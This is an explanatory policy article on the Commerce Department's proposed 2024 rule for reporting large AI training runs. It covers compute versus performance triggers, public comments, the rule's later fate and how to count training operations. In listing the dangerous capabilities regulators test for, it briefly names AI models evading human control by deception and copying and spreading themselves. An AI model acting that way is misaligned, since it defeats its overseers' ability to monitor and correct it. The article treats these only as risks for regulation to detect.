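# Which AI Developers Must Report to the Commerce Department: Compute Thresholds and Performance-Based Thresholds

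## The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule and what became of it

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls and surveys defence industries, proposed a rule requiring anyone training an AI model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to report every quarter on what they were building. BIS never put the rule into force. Any reporting rule needs a trigger, the condition that determines which developers must report. The proposed text is still worth reading closely because it contains two different ideas for that trigger, one based on the computation that goes into a model and the other on what the model can do.

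A compute threshold is a cutoff on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts those numbers until the model handles its training data well. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, and one addition or multiplication by a chip is one operation (engineers often write FLOP, for floating-point operation). The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

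A performance-based threshold, which much of the literature calls a capability threshold, is a cutoff for a model's scores on a set of test tasks. The tests most relevant to security are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do a specific harmful thing, such as finding a software flaw and writing code to exploit it.

### The executive order and the statute behind it

The proposal began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from two groups, according to BIS in the Federal Register (2024). The first was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, potential "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large general models that perform at a high level, or could easily be made to, at tasks posing serious security risks. The second was anyone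 who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster, meaning many machines networked to work on one job. This second group had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. The order set numerical cutoffs for both groups and required the Department to keep them up to date.

An executive order cannot by itself compel private companies to hand over information, so the President needed a statute. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep American industry able to supply the national defence. The Act lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony when necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. Congress specified that this power covers studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. Executive Order 13603 had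 already delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.

Because of this choice of statute, BIS had to connect each question it wanted to ask with the defence industrial base; the possibility that powerful AI might endanger the public was not enough. It made four arguments in the Federal Register. First, makers of aircraft, missiles, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already build AI into their products, so the government needs to know how many US companies can produce the most capable models and whether that supply needs support. Second, unreliable models in such products could cause accidents, some of them fatal, so the government needs to know how developers train and test them. Third, hostile actors might disable or manipulate the models, so the developers' security is a defence matter. Fourth, foreign adversaries or non-state groups might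 use such models to build weapons, and the government has to prepare industry for that possibility.

The last argument is the closest to the wider public debate about AI risk and arguably fits least well under an industrial statute. BIS connected it to the statute by reasoning that test results would show whether the defence industrial base needed new investment, or whether safeguards against theft and misuse were adequate. All four arguments concern the abilities, reliability and security of models, and none depends on how many operations a developer used. BIS proposed the compute figure as a way to identify the companies that should report.

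### From a survey to a standing rule

BIS began collecting information before it had a regulation in place. On 26 January 2024, it issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. Major AI developers and compute providers answered it, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. BIS called the survey a pilot in its September announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

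Unlike a survey of this kind, which the agency sends to companies it chooses, a standing rule needs a precise trigger so that companies, including those the agency has never heard of, can work out for themselves whether they are covered. BIS published a proposal for such a rule on 11 September 2024, with a month for public comment. The rule would have added section 702.7 to the Department's regulations on industrial surveys. Companies that had already fully answered the January survey would have reported only changes since then.

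The rule applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning citizens and permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. Universities and non-profit research centres were covered as well as businesses. A covered person had to notify BIS on crossing either of two thresholds.

For models, the cutoff was a training run of more than 10^26 operations. Chips spend much of their time on a combined step that multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and a note from BIS required developers to count that step as two operations. A run of 6 × 10^25 such steps therefore comes to 1.2 × 10^26 operations and is reportable, but a developer who counted each step once would wrongly conclude that it was well under the cutoff.

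To meet the cutoff, a cluster's machines had to be linked, directly or through one another, by data-centre networking faster than 300 gigabits per second, and together they had to have a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training. BIS wanted that maximum calculated "without sparsity", which rules out the higher figures that chipmakers quote for calculations where the chip can skip many numbers because they are zero.

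A cluster running at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, and at a third of it the same run would take about five weeks. The cluster threshold therefore roughly covers owners whose machines could complete a reportable training run in a matter of weeks, whether or not they planned to.

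The order also set a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general cutoff, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. BIS left these models out of the proposed rule and said it would address them in a separate survey.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies would exceed the cutoffs, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the 10^26 cutoff. It expected the paperwork to take 5,000 hours a year in total. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's time. Because the companies were few and large, BIS certified that the rule would have no significant effect on small businesses. It expected the number of covered companies to grow as the technology advanced, but noted that later changes to the cutoffs might limit the growth.

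### How a developer would have reported

Under the proposed rule, a covered person would first email BIS a notice of any "applicable activities", meaning training runs or clusters over the cutoffs, that were under way or planned for the next six months. Notices would be due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Because they were due every three months and each covered the next six, a training run planned well in advance would normally appear in two notices before it began, so BIS would have known about it before there was a model to test.

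The notice itself would have contained little information. Most of it would have come from the company's answers to questions that BIS sent in response, which would have been due within 30 calendar days. The proposal set no deadline for BIS to send the questions. If the notice or the answers were incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to resubmit after BIS notified it, and another 14 days each time a resubmission was still incomplete. The company would have had seven days to answer follow-up questions that only clarified an earlier answer, and could have asked for more time.

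BIS had to cover four subjects in its questions and was free to add others:

1. current or planned work on training, developing or producing dual-use foundation models, including the physical and digital protection of the training process;
2. who owned and who held the weights of such models, and how the company guarded them;
3. the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as adversaries and look for a system's flaws, along with the measures the company had taken in response;
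4. other information on the safety and reliability of these models, or on activities or risks of concern to national security.

BIS wanted the results of any red-team tests that developers had run to see whether a model could discover and exploit software vulnerabilities, influence real or virtual events, copy and spread itself, or help non-state groups obtain biological weapons. It did not tell developers to run these tests.

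A company that no longer had anything to report had to affirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had no applicable activities. After that, it could stop filing until it had new activities to report. The Defense Production Act required BIS to treat submissions as confidential business information and barred it from publishing them unless the President determined that withholding them was contrary to the national defence. BIS still asked for advice on how to collect and store the information, which it called "extremely sensitive", and invited comments on the quarterly schedule and the cutoffs.

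### A compute trigger and a performance definition

BIS presented the proposal as a rule about dual-use foundation models and copied the order's definition of the term into it. The definition requires that a model be trained on broad data, generally use self-supervision (learning from the data itself, without human labels on each example), contain at least tens of billions of parameters, and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It also requires that the model show "high levels of performance", or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy, or public health or safety. BIS gave three examples: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws; and evading human control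 by deception. A model with the underlying ability still counted if its developer added safeguards for end users.

Under the proposed section 702.7(a)(1), the duty to notify arises from "any AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations". This trigger does not mention broad data, parameters or dangerous tasks. The same section defines an AI model so broadly that it covers practically any machine-learning system that turns inputs into outputs. A developer would need only its compute budget to decide whether to send the April email.

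The proposed rule's preamble does not quite match its regulatory text. In the preamble, BIS wrote that a "dual-use foundation model training run" triggers reporting above 10^26 operations, so a run would have to meet both the model definition and the compute threshold. The law firm Paul, Weiss mixed the two wordings in its summary of the proposal. Under a heading about dual-use foundation models, it described the trigger as an AI model training run above the cutoff. On the preamble's wording, a company planning a run six months away would first have to predict whether the model would be good at dangerous tasks, and would not have to report if it predicted that the model would not be. If BIS had adopted both passages unchanged, the regulatory text would ordinarily have controlled, with the preamble as an aid to interpreting it.

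Three invented cases show how far apart the trigger and the definition lie in the regulatory text.

| Model | Must the developer notify BIS? | Is it a dual-use foundation model? |
|---|---|---|
| General language model, 2 × 10^26 operations, good at exploiting software flaws | Yes | Yes, if it has tens of billions of parameters |
| Weather-forecasting model, 2 × 10^26 operations | Yes | No: narrow data, narrow use |
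| General language model, 5 × 10^25 operations, equally good at exploiting software flaws | No | Yes, if it has tens of billions of parameters |

The rule would have placed a light burden on the weather forecaster. After sending its notice and receiving the questions, the forecaster could have pointed out that the first three subjects concern only dual-use foundation models. Only the part of the fourth on activities or risks of concern to national security extends beyond those models.

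The smaller language model is the harder case, because section 4.2 was meant to find such models, but its developer would not have had to notify BIS. The text partly remedies this, perhaps by accident, since its questions about dual-use foundation models are not limited to models above 10^26 operations. BIS could therefore have asked a developer that had to report one very large run about its smaller dangerous models too, but it would not have questioned a developer that had only the smaller model.

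Under BIS's 2024 proposed rule, compute would have determined which companies had to report, and performance would then have determined what they had to report on. The proposal specified no test, passing score or outside examiner for deciding when performance at a dangerous task was "high", so the company answering the questions would have made the first judgement.

### What happened after January 2025

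President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, four months after BIS published its proposed rule. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports but left in place the Defense Production Act and the older delegation under which BIS conducts its surveys, so the proposed rule did not automatically lapse.

The spring 2025 edition of the Unified Agenda, a periodic list of federal agencies' pending regulations, still placed the AI reporting rule at the "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). This is weak evidence that anyone meant to finish the rule, because new items in the listing have an asterisk and the reporting rule has none, which suggests that BIS had carried the entry over from an earlier edition.

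The proposed rule's status after that is unclear. The Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* covers November 2025 to October 2026. A summary of that agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg does not list the reporting rule as pending, completed or withdrawn, but the summary covers only rules that affect international trade, which may exclude a domestic reporting duty. The rule's identification number is also missing from the Commerce entries in the *Regulatory Reform Report*, a list of regulatory actions completed in fiscal year 2025 from OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations. A withdrawn proposal might not count as a completed action, however. Neither list confirms or rules out a formal withdrawal. The uncertainty makes little practical difference to developers, because a proposed rule binds nobody until the agency adopts it.

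The Department's other use of the 10^26 figure did become law for a while. On 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS announced an export regulation known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also created a control on model weights, classified as 4E091. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI And Controls On Advanced Computing* (2025) sets out its terms. The control covered closed-weight models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with 10^26 or more operations. Exporting their weights anywhere required a licence unless an exception applied. BIS would presume approval for eighteen foreign destinations, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Taiwan, and denial for all others.

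Under this control, an exporter needed a licence if a model's weights were unpublished and its compute was over the threshold, regardless of what the model could do. The control did not define dangerous performance. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the threshold as a proxy for a model's capabilities, borrowed from the 2023 order. Relying on this proxy had more serious consequences here than in the reporting rule. The developer of a harmless model over the threshold could have lost a foreign market, whereas the reporting rule would only have required some correspondence.

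In practice, companies never had to comply with the rule. It took effect at once, but its main compliance date was 15 May 2025, according to the congressional audit office GAO, and that same month BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out that this did not repeal the rule, and the control on weights stayed in the regulations for another year and a half. BIS removed it with an interim rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", effective 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the new rule deletes the 4E091 control, along with a companion provision that had extended it to certain models produced abroad.

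The November rule's cutoff is based on chip capacity, measured in units of "total processing performance", rather than on the compute used to train a model. It applies to foreign data centres that give companies headquartered in China, Macau and certain other destinations remote access to more than 12 million of these units. Exporters who know that advanced chips are going to such a data centre need a licence. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) places the rule's reporting requirements in the context of exports and transfers of advanced computing items. A company that trains a model on its own machines in the United States does not have to report under the rule merely because the training run was large.

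As of the end of November 2026, therefore, BIS has no rule in force requiring AI developers to report training runs, at 10^26 operations or any other threshold. The quarterly notice never became mandatory, and the licence requirement for weights is gone. The federal government has meanwhile turned to performance for a different purpose. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 uses a classified test of cyber capability to select models for government review.

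## What a reporting trigger has to do

BIS used the same threshold, 10^26 operations, for both a reporting requirement and an export licence requirement. A company that has to report can keep working, but one that needs a licence may not get it, and one ordered to stop may lose the use of its model altogether. A trigger that is accurate enough for reporting can therefore be much too crude for licensing. Comparing compute and performance as triggers is of little use without saying what happens to the developers they cover.

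### Six tests for any trigger

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists six properties that make training compute useful to regulators. Compute tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to circumvent, and rises with a developer's budget. Developers can estimate it before they start training, and outsiders can verify it. The paper was defending compute, so compute naturally does well on its list. A more neutral version, with a test for revision added, has six tests. A developer should be able to know in advance whether it is covered, and the government should be able to check cheaply. The trigger should miss few dangerous models, catch few harmless ones, and be hard to avoid. The agency should also be able to revise it.

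Advance knowledge matters especially for a duty to report, because companies have to work out for themselves whether they are covered. By contrast, an agency that orders a company to stop has to name the company and can examine the model first. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*, a reprint of a law firm's note, says that failing to comply with the proposed rule could lead to a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. A large technology company could easily pay the fine, but its staff would have reason to worry about prison.

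A reporting trigger should be easy to check because the companies that most need checking are the ones that don't report. A licence applicant has to supply evidence to get the licence, but officials get none from a company that stays silent. To check compute, they could ask the data centre. Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud provider can monitor how much computation a customer uses without seeing the model's design or training data. To check a test score, officials need access to the model or a tester they trust.

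Every cutoff will miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones, and moving it to reduce one error usually increases the other. For reporting, misses are worse, because a company that reports a harmless model loses some working hours, while officials may not learn of an unreported dangerous model in time to examine or restrict it. A mistaken order to stop can destroy a legitimate product, so the agency needs much stronger evidence before issuing one. Heim and Koessler accordingly recommend that, all else equal, stricter requirements have higher thresholds.

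The more a company gains by avoiding a trigger, the harder the trigger must be to avoid. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who cuts compute while using the same algorithms gets a weaker model, but that a developer might lower its model's score on a particular benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and keep nearly all of the model's ability. Few companies would weaken an expensive model to avoid some paperwork, but they would have a much stronger reason to do so if it let them avoid needing an export licence. Reporting also involves disclosing trade secrets, which some companies would go to considerable lengths to keep private.

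A reporting rule is easier to revise than a licensing rule, because companies are less likely to have built their business plans around the cutoff. The executive order counted clusters with networking above 100 gigabits per second, and BIS had already raised this to 300 in its proposal, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). The reports also provide some of the evidence for revising the rule, since they show what developers can do with a given amount of compute.

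Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the tests conflict. Measures that are easy to take, such as compute, tend to be less closely related to risk than measures that are harder to take. The conflict is greatest over timing.

### The timing problem

The notice due on 15 April would have covered activities planned until 15 October. Suppose a developer intends to start a three-month training run on 1 October. By April it has already designed the model, planned the training data and booked the chips, so it can estimate how many operations the run will use. The model will not be finished until about 1 January, eight and a half months after the notice was due, and its test scores will come later still. If the trigger were a score, the developer could not know in April whether it had to notify BIS.

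A company is likely to estimate the compute for a training run carefully before it begins, because large runs are so expensive. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million. They assume that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic, and they leave out staff and all computing beyond the main run.

A performance trigger could avoid the timing problem in several ways, but each has a drawback. BIS could ask developers to forecast scores and report if the forecast is high. The duty would then depend on the company's own prediction, as it does under the preamble's wording, and officials would struggle to prove that a low forecast was dishonest. Palisade Research, which commented on the rule, wanted BIS to collect forecasts of dangerous capabilities, but only from companies that were already reporting, so a bad forecast would not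 let anyone escape the rule. BIS could instead use the score of the developer's previous model, which the developer already knows in April. That would cover established companies but miss a new one whose first large model was dangerous.

The simplest remedy is to drop the six-month look-ahead and require a report soon after a model reaches a certain score. This would largely solve the timing problem if the government wanted only the results of red-team tests on the finished model, which do not exist until after the training run. But BIS also asks how a company protects the training process, and those answers are most useful before or during the run, when the company can still tighten its security.

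BIS did not propose to make developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, and a developer that runs none has no score to report. A performance trigger would therefore also need to require testing, or developers could avoid reporting by not testing. Required testing would cost developers much more than reporting by email.

A compute threshold does not remove every surprise either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a non-profit in Berkeley, told BIS that developers cannot always foresee six months of work, and that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance, and possibly risk, on shorter time scales. It wanted companies to report promptly, for example within one business week, if they unexpectedly decided to train a model above the cutoff. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, Chaudhry (2024) asked in *Input on Federal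 AI Reporting Requirements* for a report within a week whenever a company discovered unexpected dual-use capabilities. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, also favoured extra reports on sudden breakthroughs. These proposals all supplement the quarterly notice, which suggests that planned compute use and unplanned discoveries need different deadlines.

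### What mistakes cost

BIS estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year for zero to 15 companies. If there are 15, that averages about 333 hours each, or 83 hours a quarter. BIS published no breakdown, so 333 is best read as the average for 15 companies. If only five companies shared the same total, they would average 1,000 hours each. The arithmetic therefore does not support the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's (2024) reading of 333 hours as the most that BIS expected of any company.

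Trade associations thought the estimate was too low. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) wrote that the estimate "vastly underestimates" the work. The Chamber surveyed its members and explained that a report would involve the teams that run the computers, build and test the models, forecast customers' demand and give legal advice. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) agreed that the work would take considerably longer than estimated. None of the three gave its own estimate. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) that the cost was minimal compared with the cost of developing large models or running the clusters.

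Both sides can be right. At an assumed $150 an hour, BIS's 333 hours come to about $50,000 a year, or 0.07% of the $70 million cost of a run at the cutoff. If the true burden is ten times higher, it is still only 0.7%.

These numbers show how wide a net BIS could justify. Let *c* be the cost of one more report, *V* the value to the government of hearing about a model that turns out to be dangerous, and *p* the chance that the additional model is dangerous. Including the model is worthwhile when

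*p* × *V* > *c*, or *p* > *c* / *V*.

If *V* is $10 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, and *c* is $50,000, the break-even chance is 0.5%, so BIS could accept 199 harmless reports for every dangerous model. If the trade associations are right that reporting costs more, and the true cost is ten times higher, the break-even chance rises to 5%, or 19 harmless reports for each dangerous model. If developers instead had to obtain a licence, and the delay cost them $5 million, at least half of the models covered would have to be dangerous at the same *V*. A licence can prevent harm directly and so may be worth more than a report, but it would have to be worth $1 billion per dangerous model to justify covering 199 harmless models for each dangerous one.

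Officials also have to read what companies send. If a lower cutoff brought in 100 companies, then at BIS's figure of 333 hours per company, industry would spend 33,300 hours a year, or about $5 million on the same assumption, and BIS would receive up to 400 sets of answers. SIIA warned that collecting too much information could make it less useful to the agency. This is a fair objection to long questionnaires, but a weaker one to a wide trigger with a short first notice, because officials could decide quickly which companies deserve further questions.

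SIIA and CCIA preferred to cut the frequency to once or twice a year, and the Chamber asked for annual reports. An annual notice that looks six months ahead leaves half the year uncovered. A company could file in January, decide in June to start a run in August, and finish it by November, and BIS might not hear of it until the following January. Notices twice a year would cover the whole year, but they would still miss plans made after a filing.

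A performance trigger would also change who has to report. BIS could rule out a significant effect on small businesses because crossing the compute cutoffs took "vast computing power". Under a performance trigger, a start-up with 20 staff might have to report a small model that scored well at finding software flaws, and 333 hours of work would be a serious burden for it. The government might still want to hear from that start-up, but BIS could not have used the same reasoning to certify the rule.

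### Whether different functions settle the dispute

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that it is often unnecessary to choose between measures, because different thresholds serve different purposes. It treats a compute threshold as an easy initial filter for models that deserve a closer look. A capability threshold, the paper's term for a performance-based one, can then determine whether a developer must add safety measures before it trains or releases a model.

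A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm itself. Under US aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once per billion flight hours. An AI equivalent might cap the increase in the chance that criminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the ideal basis for decisions in theory, but they judge current estimates of AI risk too unreliable for that. They would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds.

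The argument does answer one common complaint. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) calls computing power "a poor measure of AI model risk". Koessler and colleagues also describe compute as a very imperfect proxy, but still recommend it for the first step. A filter that only starts a correspondence does not have to measure risk well. By the same reasoning, the export control on model weights misused compute, because no closer look followed.

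If a compute threshold catches too many models, capability tests can clear the harmless ones, but nobody tests the models that fall below it. The Center for Data Innovation is mainly worried about capable models trained with less compute, so using the compute threshold only as a first filter doesn't address its concern. Heim and Koessler concede that some low-compute models could present significant risks, and would leave part of the problem to other regulation. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many such models there are, which can't be determined from an account of what each threshold is for.

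It is also hard to limit the obligations that come with a filter. Heim and Koessler allow regulators to attach a few precautionary safety measures to a compute threshold, provided that developers can drop any that prove unnecessary. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations to notify the European Commission, evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Heim and Koessler find the Act mostly consistent with their advice, since much of what it requires is further scrutiny. Still, a company subject to all these requirements has good reason to care whether the filter included it by mistake.

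The division of roles between compute and performance also depends on what can be measured now. Heim and Koessler exclude capability evaluations from the first step "at least currently", because they are not easy enough to run and come too late. Someone who expects inexpensive, reliable tests of half-trained models could accept this argument and still want performance to play a larger part in the filtering. Koessler co-wrote both papers, and all the authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, so the papers amount to one developed position rather than two independent ones.

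The argument shows that nobody has to choose a single measure for every purpose. But for a reporting rule, it doesn't settle how many dangerous models a compute filter misses or how much a developer should have to do merely for crossing the cutoff.

### What commenters asked for

BIS invited comments on its "collection thresholds" in docket BIS-2024-0047. Most of the few letters that are easy to find outside the docket come from research institutes and trade associations. Hugging Face (2024), a company that hosts openly shared models, filed a comment, but no letters from Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft have surfaced. The trade associations' letters are therefore the main evidence of the industry's position on thresholds.

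SIIA and CCIA did not oppose a compute trigger. They wanted companies to count operations in the same way, following principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. CCIA also found the terms "training" and "training run" unclear and asked BIS to list activities that companies need not report. SIIA warned that the benchmarks popular at the time were imperfect, could be gamed to some extent and were likely to change. SIIA was discussing the questionnaire, but its warning would apply more strongly to a score that decided who had to answer it. The Chamber took no position on the cutoff.

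Several research and advocacy groups supported using compute as the trigger, with reservations. MIRI called it an imperfect measure but apparently the best available, and urged BIS to update the cutoff regularly. MIRI expected that better algorithms might require lowering the cutoff, whereas BIS had suggested that its updates might limit how many companies the rule covered. The Center for AI Policy supported compute as an "interim and evolving threshold". Chaudhry kept the executive order's definitions, but suggested in a footnote that 10^19 operations per second might suit clusters better than 10^20. The lower figure would cover clusters able to complete a reportable run of 10^26 operations in about 116 days.

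Palisade Research came closest to asking for both triggers. In addition to the regular notices, it wanted companies to tell BIS within five days of any major capability improvement with imminent implications for national defence. In an earlier BIS docket on cloud customers, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2024) similarly advised the agency to use an adjustable compute threshold to decide which models were "large", and treated their potential for malicious cyber activity as a separate question.

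The Center for Data Innovation wanted BIS to replace the compute cutoff with performance-based thresholds that would change as AI did. It argued that this would bring BIS into line with NIST AI 800-1, draft guidance from another part of the Commerce Department on managing the misuse of AI models. It did not propose a test, a passing score or a date by which a developer would need to know its result. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, also drew on the guidance in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024). It called the proposal "thoughtfully limited in scope" and asked for no change to the trigger. It wanted BIS to use the guidance in deciding which test results companies should report, and suggested benchmarks for biology, cyberattacks and self-replication.

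## How to count training compute

A developer can estimate training compute from the model's design and the amount of data, or from the chips and how long they run. Either method takes a few lines of arithmetic. Deciding which operations to count is harder, and BIS left most of that open in its 2024 proposal.

### Counting from the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so this "forward pass" takes about two operations per parameter. During training, a "backward pass" then works out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. That makes six operations per parameter for every token:

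*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is training compute, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens processed in training.

A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of BIS's cutoff. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26, so its developer would have had to notify BIS. The factor of six counts a combined multiplication and addition as two operations, as BIS's rule does.

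Both inputs are easy to get wrong. Many large models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters process each token. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to how the research organisation fills in its database of AI models, counts only the active parameters. A model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 200 billion are active, takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train on 30 trillion tokens. If its developer used all 2 trillion in the formula, the answer would be ten times too high and well over the cutoff.

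The number of tokens must include repeats. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to count compute under the EU's AI Act, give the example of a small language model trained for 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, so *D* is about 10 trillion. The guidelines are not binding on developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

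The formula is an approximation, which a developer can check by adding up the operations in each layer of the model. Epoch AI did this for the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, and got about 7.0 × 10^18 operations. The formula gives 9.6 × 10^18, over a third too many. Much of the gap comes from the tables that turn words into numbers, which hold many parameters but need almost no arithmetic. These tables make up a far smaller share of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so the formula is more accurate near the cutoff. The formula can also give too low a count because it leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the passages the model reads at once.

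### Counting from the hardware

The other method multiplies four numbers:

*C* = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, and achieves 40% of that peak. The cluster then performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reaches 10^26 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer can calculate the operations for each period and add them.

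The weak point of this method is utilisation, the share of peak performance that the chips achieve. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30–50%. In the example, 29 days of training comes to 7.5 × 10^25 operations at 30% utilisation and 1.25 × 10^26 at 50%, so an outsider who knew the chips and the dates exactly could still not tell whether the run was reportable. Epoch AI therefore prefers to calculate compute from the model's details when it has them.

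The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute describes a cruder version, in which a developer multiplies chip-days by peak speed and ignores utilisation. At 40% utilisation, this overstates the total by a factor of 2.5. It is still a useful first check, because if the overestimate is below the cutoff, the actual total is too.

The two methods can also give different totals because they count different operations. During the forward pass, a model produces intermediate results that the backward pass needs later. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. Recalculating all of them adds a full forward pass, which raises the count for each token from six operations per parameter to eight. The chips then perform 1.2 × 10^26 operations in a run that the formula puts at 9 × 10^25. The Frontier Model Forum and the European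 Commission both exclude these repeated operations, since they save memory without improving the model. BIS's cutoff applied to a run "using" more than 10^26 operations, which on a literal reading includes the repeated ones.

### Number formats

Chips can store each number in 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer. Shorter numbers are less precise, but the chip can process more of them per second. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit formats and about twice that in 8-bit formats.

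BIS did not specify a number format for its cluster cutoff of 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits or about 50,500 at 8 bits. A cluster of 60,000 H100s therefore falls below the cutoff at 16 bits (5.9 × 10^19 operations per second) but above it at 8 bits (1.2 × 10^20). The 8-bit reading is probably better because developers do train models in 8-bit formats, but BIS should specify which format applies.

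BIS could have settled this by naming a number format or by using the measure in its own export controls. That measure, "total processing performance," is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. An H100 scores about 15,800 in either 16-bit or 8-bit format, because halving the number of bits doubles the speed.

The problem is smaller for training runs, provided that everyone counts the same way. The European Commission, the Frontier Model Forum and Epoch AI all count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Training the model with 1 trillion parameters still takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations at 8 bits, but the run finishes sooner. At the same 40% utilisation, the 100,000 H100s would pass 10^26 operations in about two weeks instead of four. A developer that calculates the total from its hardware has to use the peak speed for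 the format it trained in, since using the 16-bit figure for an 8-bit run would halve the total.

An 8-bit operation takes about half as much chip time as a 16-bit one, so if both count equally, a fixed cutoff covers cheaper and cheaper runs as developers move to shorter formats. The Frontier Model Forum defends equal counting by arguing that the number of operations is the main driver of what a model can do, but its brief gives no evidence for this. Simplicity is a better argument, because a single run can mix several formats, and a weighted count would require a record of how much work the chips did in each.

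BIS's proposal covered "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer could not have avoided the reporting requirement by switching to whole-number arithmetic. The EU's AI Act is less clear on this point because its cutoff refers only to floating-point operations.

### Where a training run begins and ends

Developers train a large language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training is all the training after that, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well.

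In the Federal Register, BIS defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". It gave examples from both pre-training and fine-tuning, so post-training counts as training. But BIS did not say whether developers should add together the compute from each stage. Suppose a company spends 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. If these count as one run, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the company has to notify BIS, but if they count as two runs, neither is reportable.

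Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, interprets the executive order as requiring developers to add up the compute used in all stages of training. This reading is more sensible because a developer could otherwise avoid the rule by splitting its training into stages. However, the words "any process" could also mean that each stage is counted separately.

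Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that only pre-training compute should count. They pointed out that the research linking compute to performance measured pre-training compute. Fine-tuning also used little compute, usually about 1% of the amount used in pre-training and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, often after another company has trained it, so including fine-tuning in the total would require repeated measurement and supervision of many more companies.

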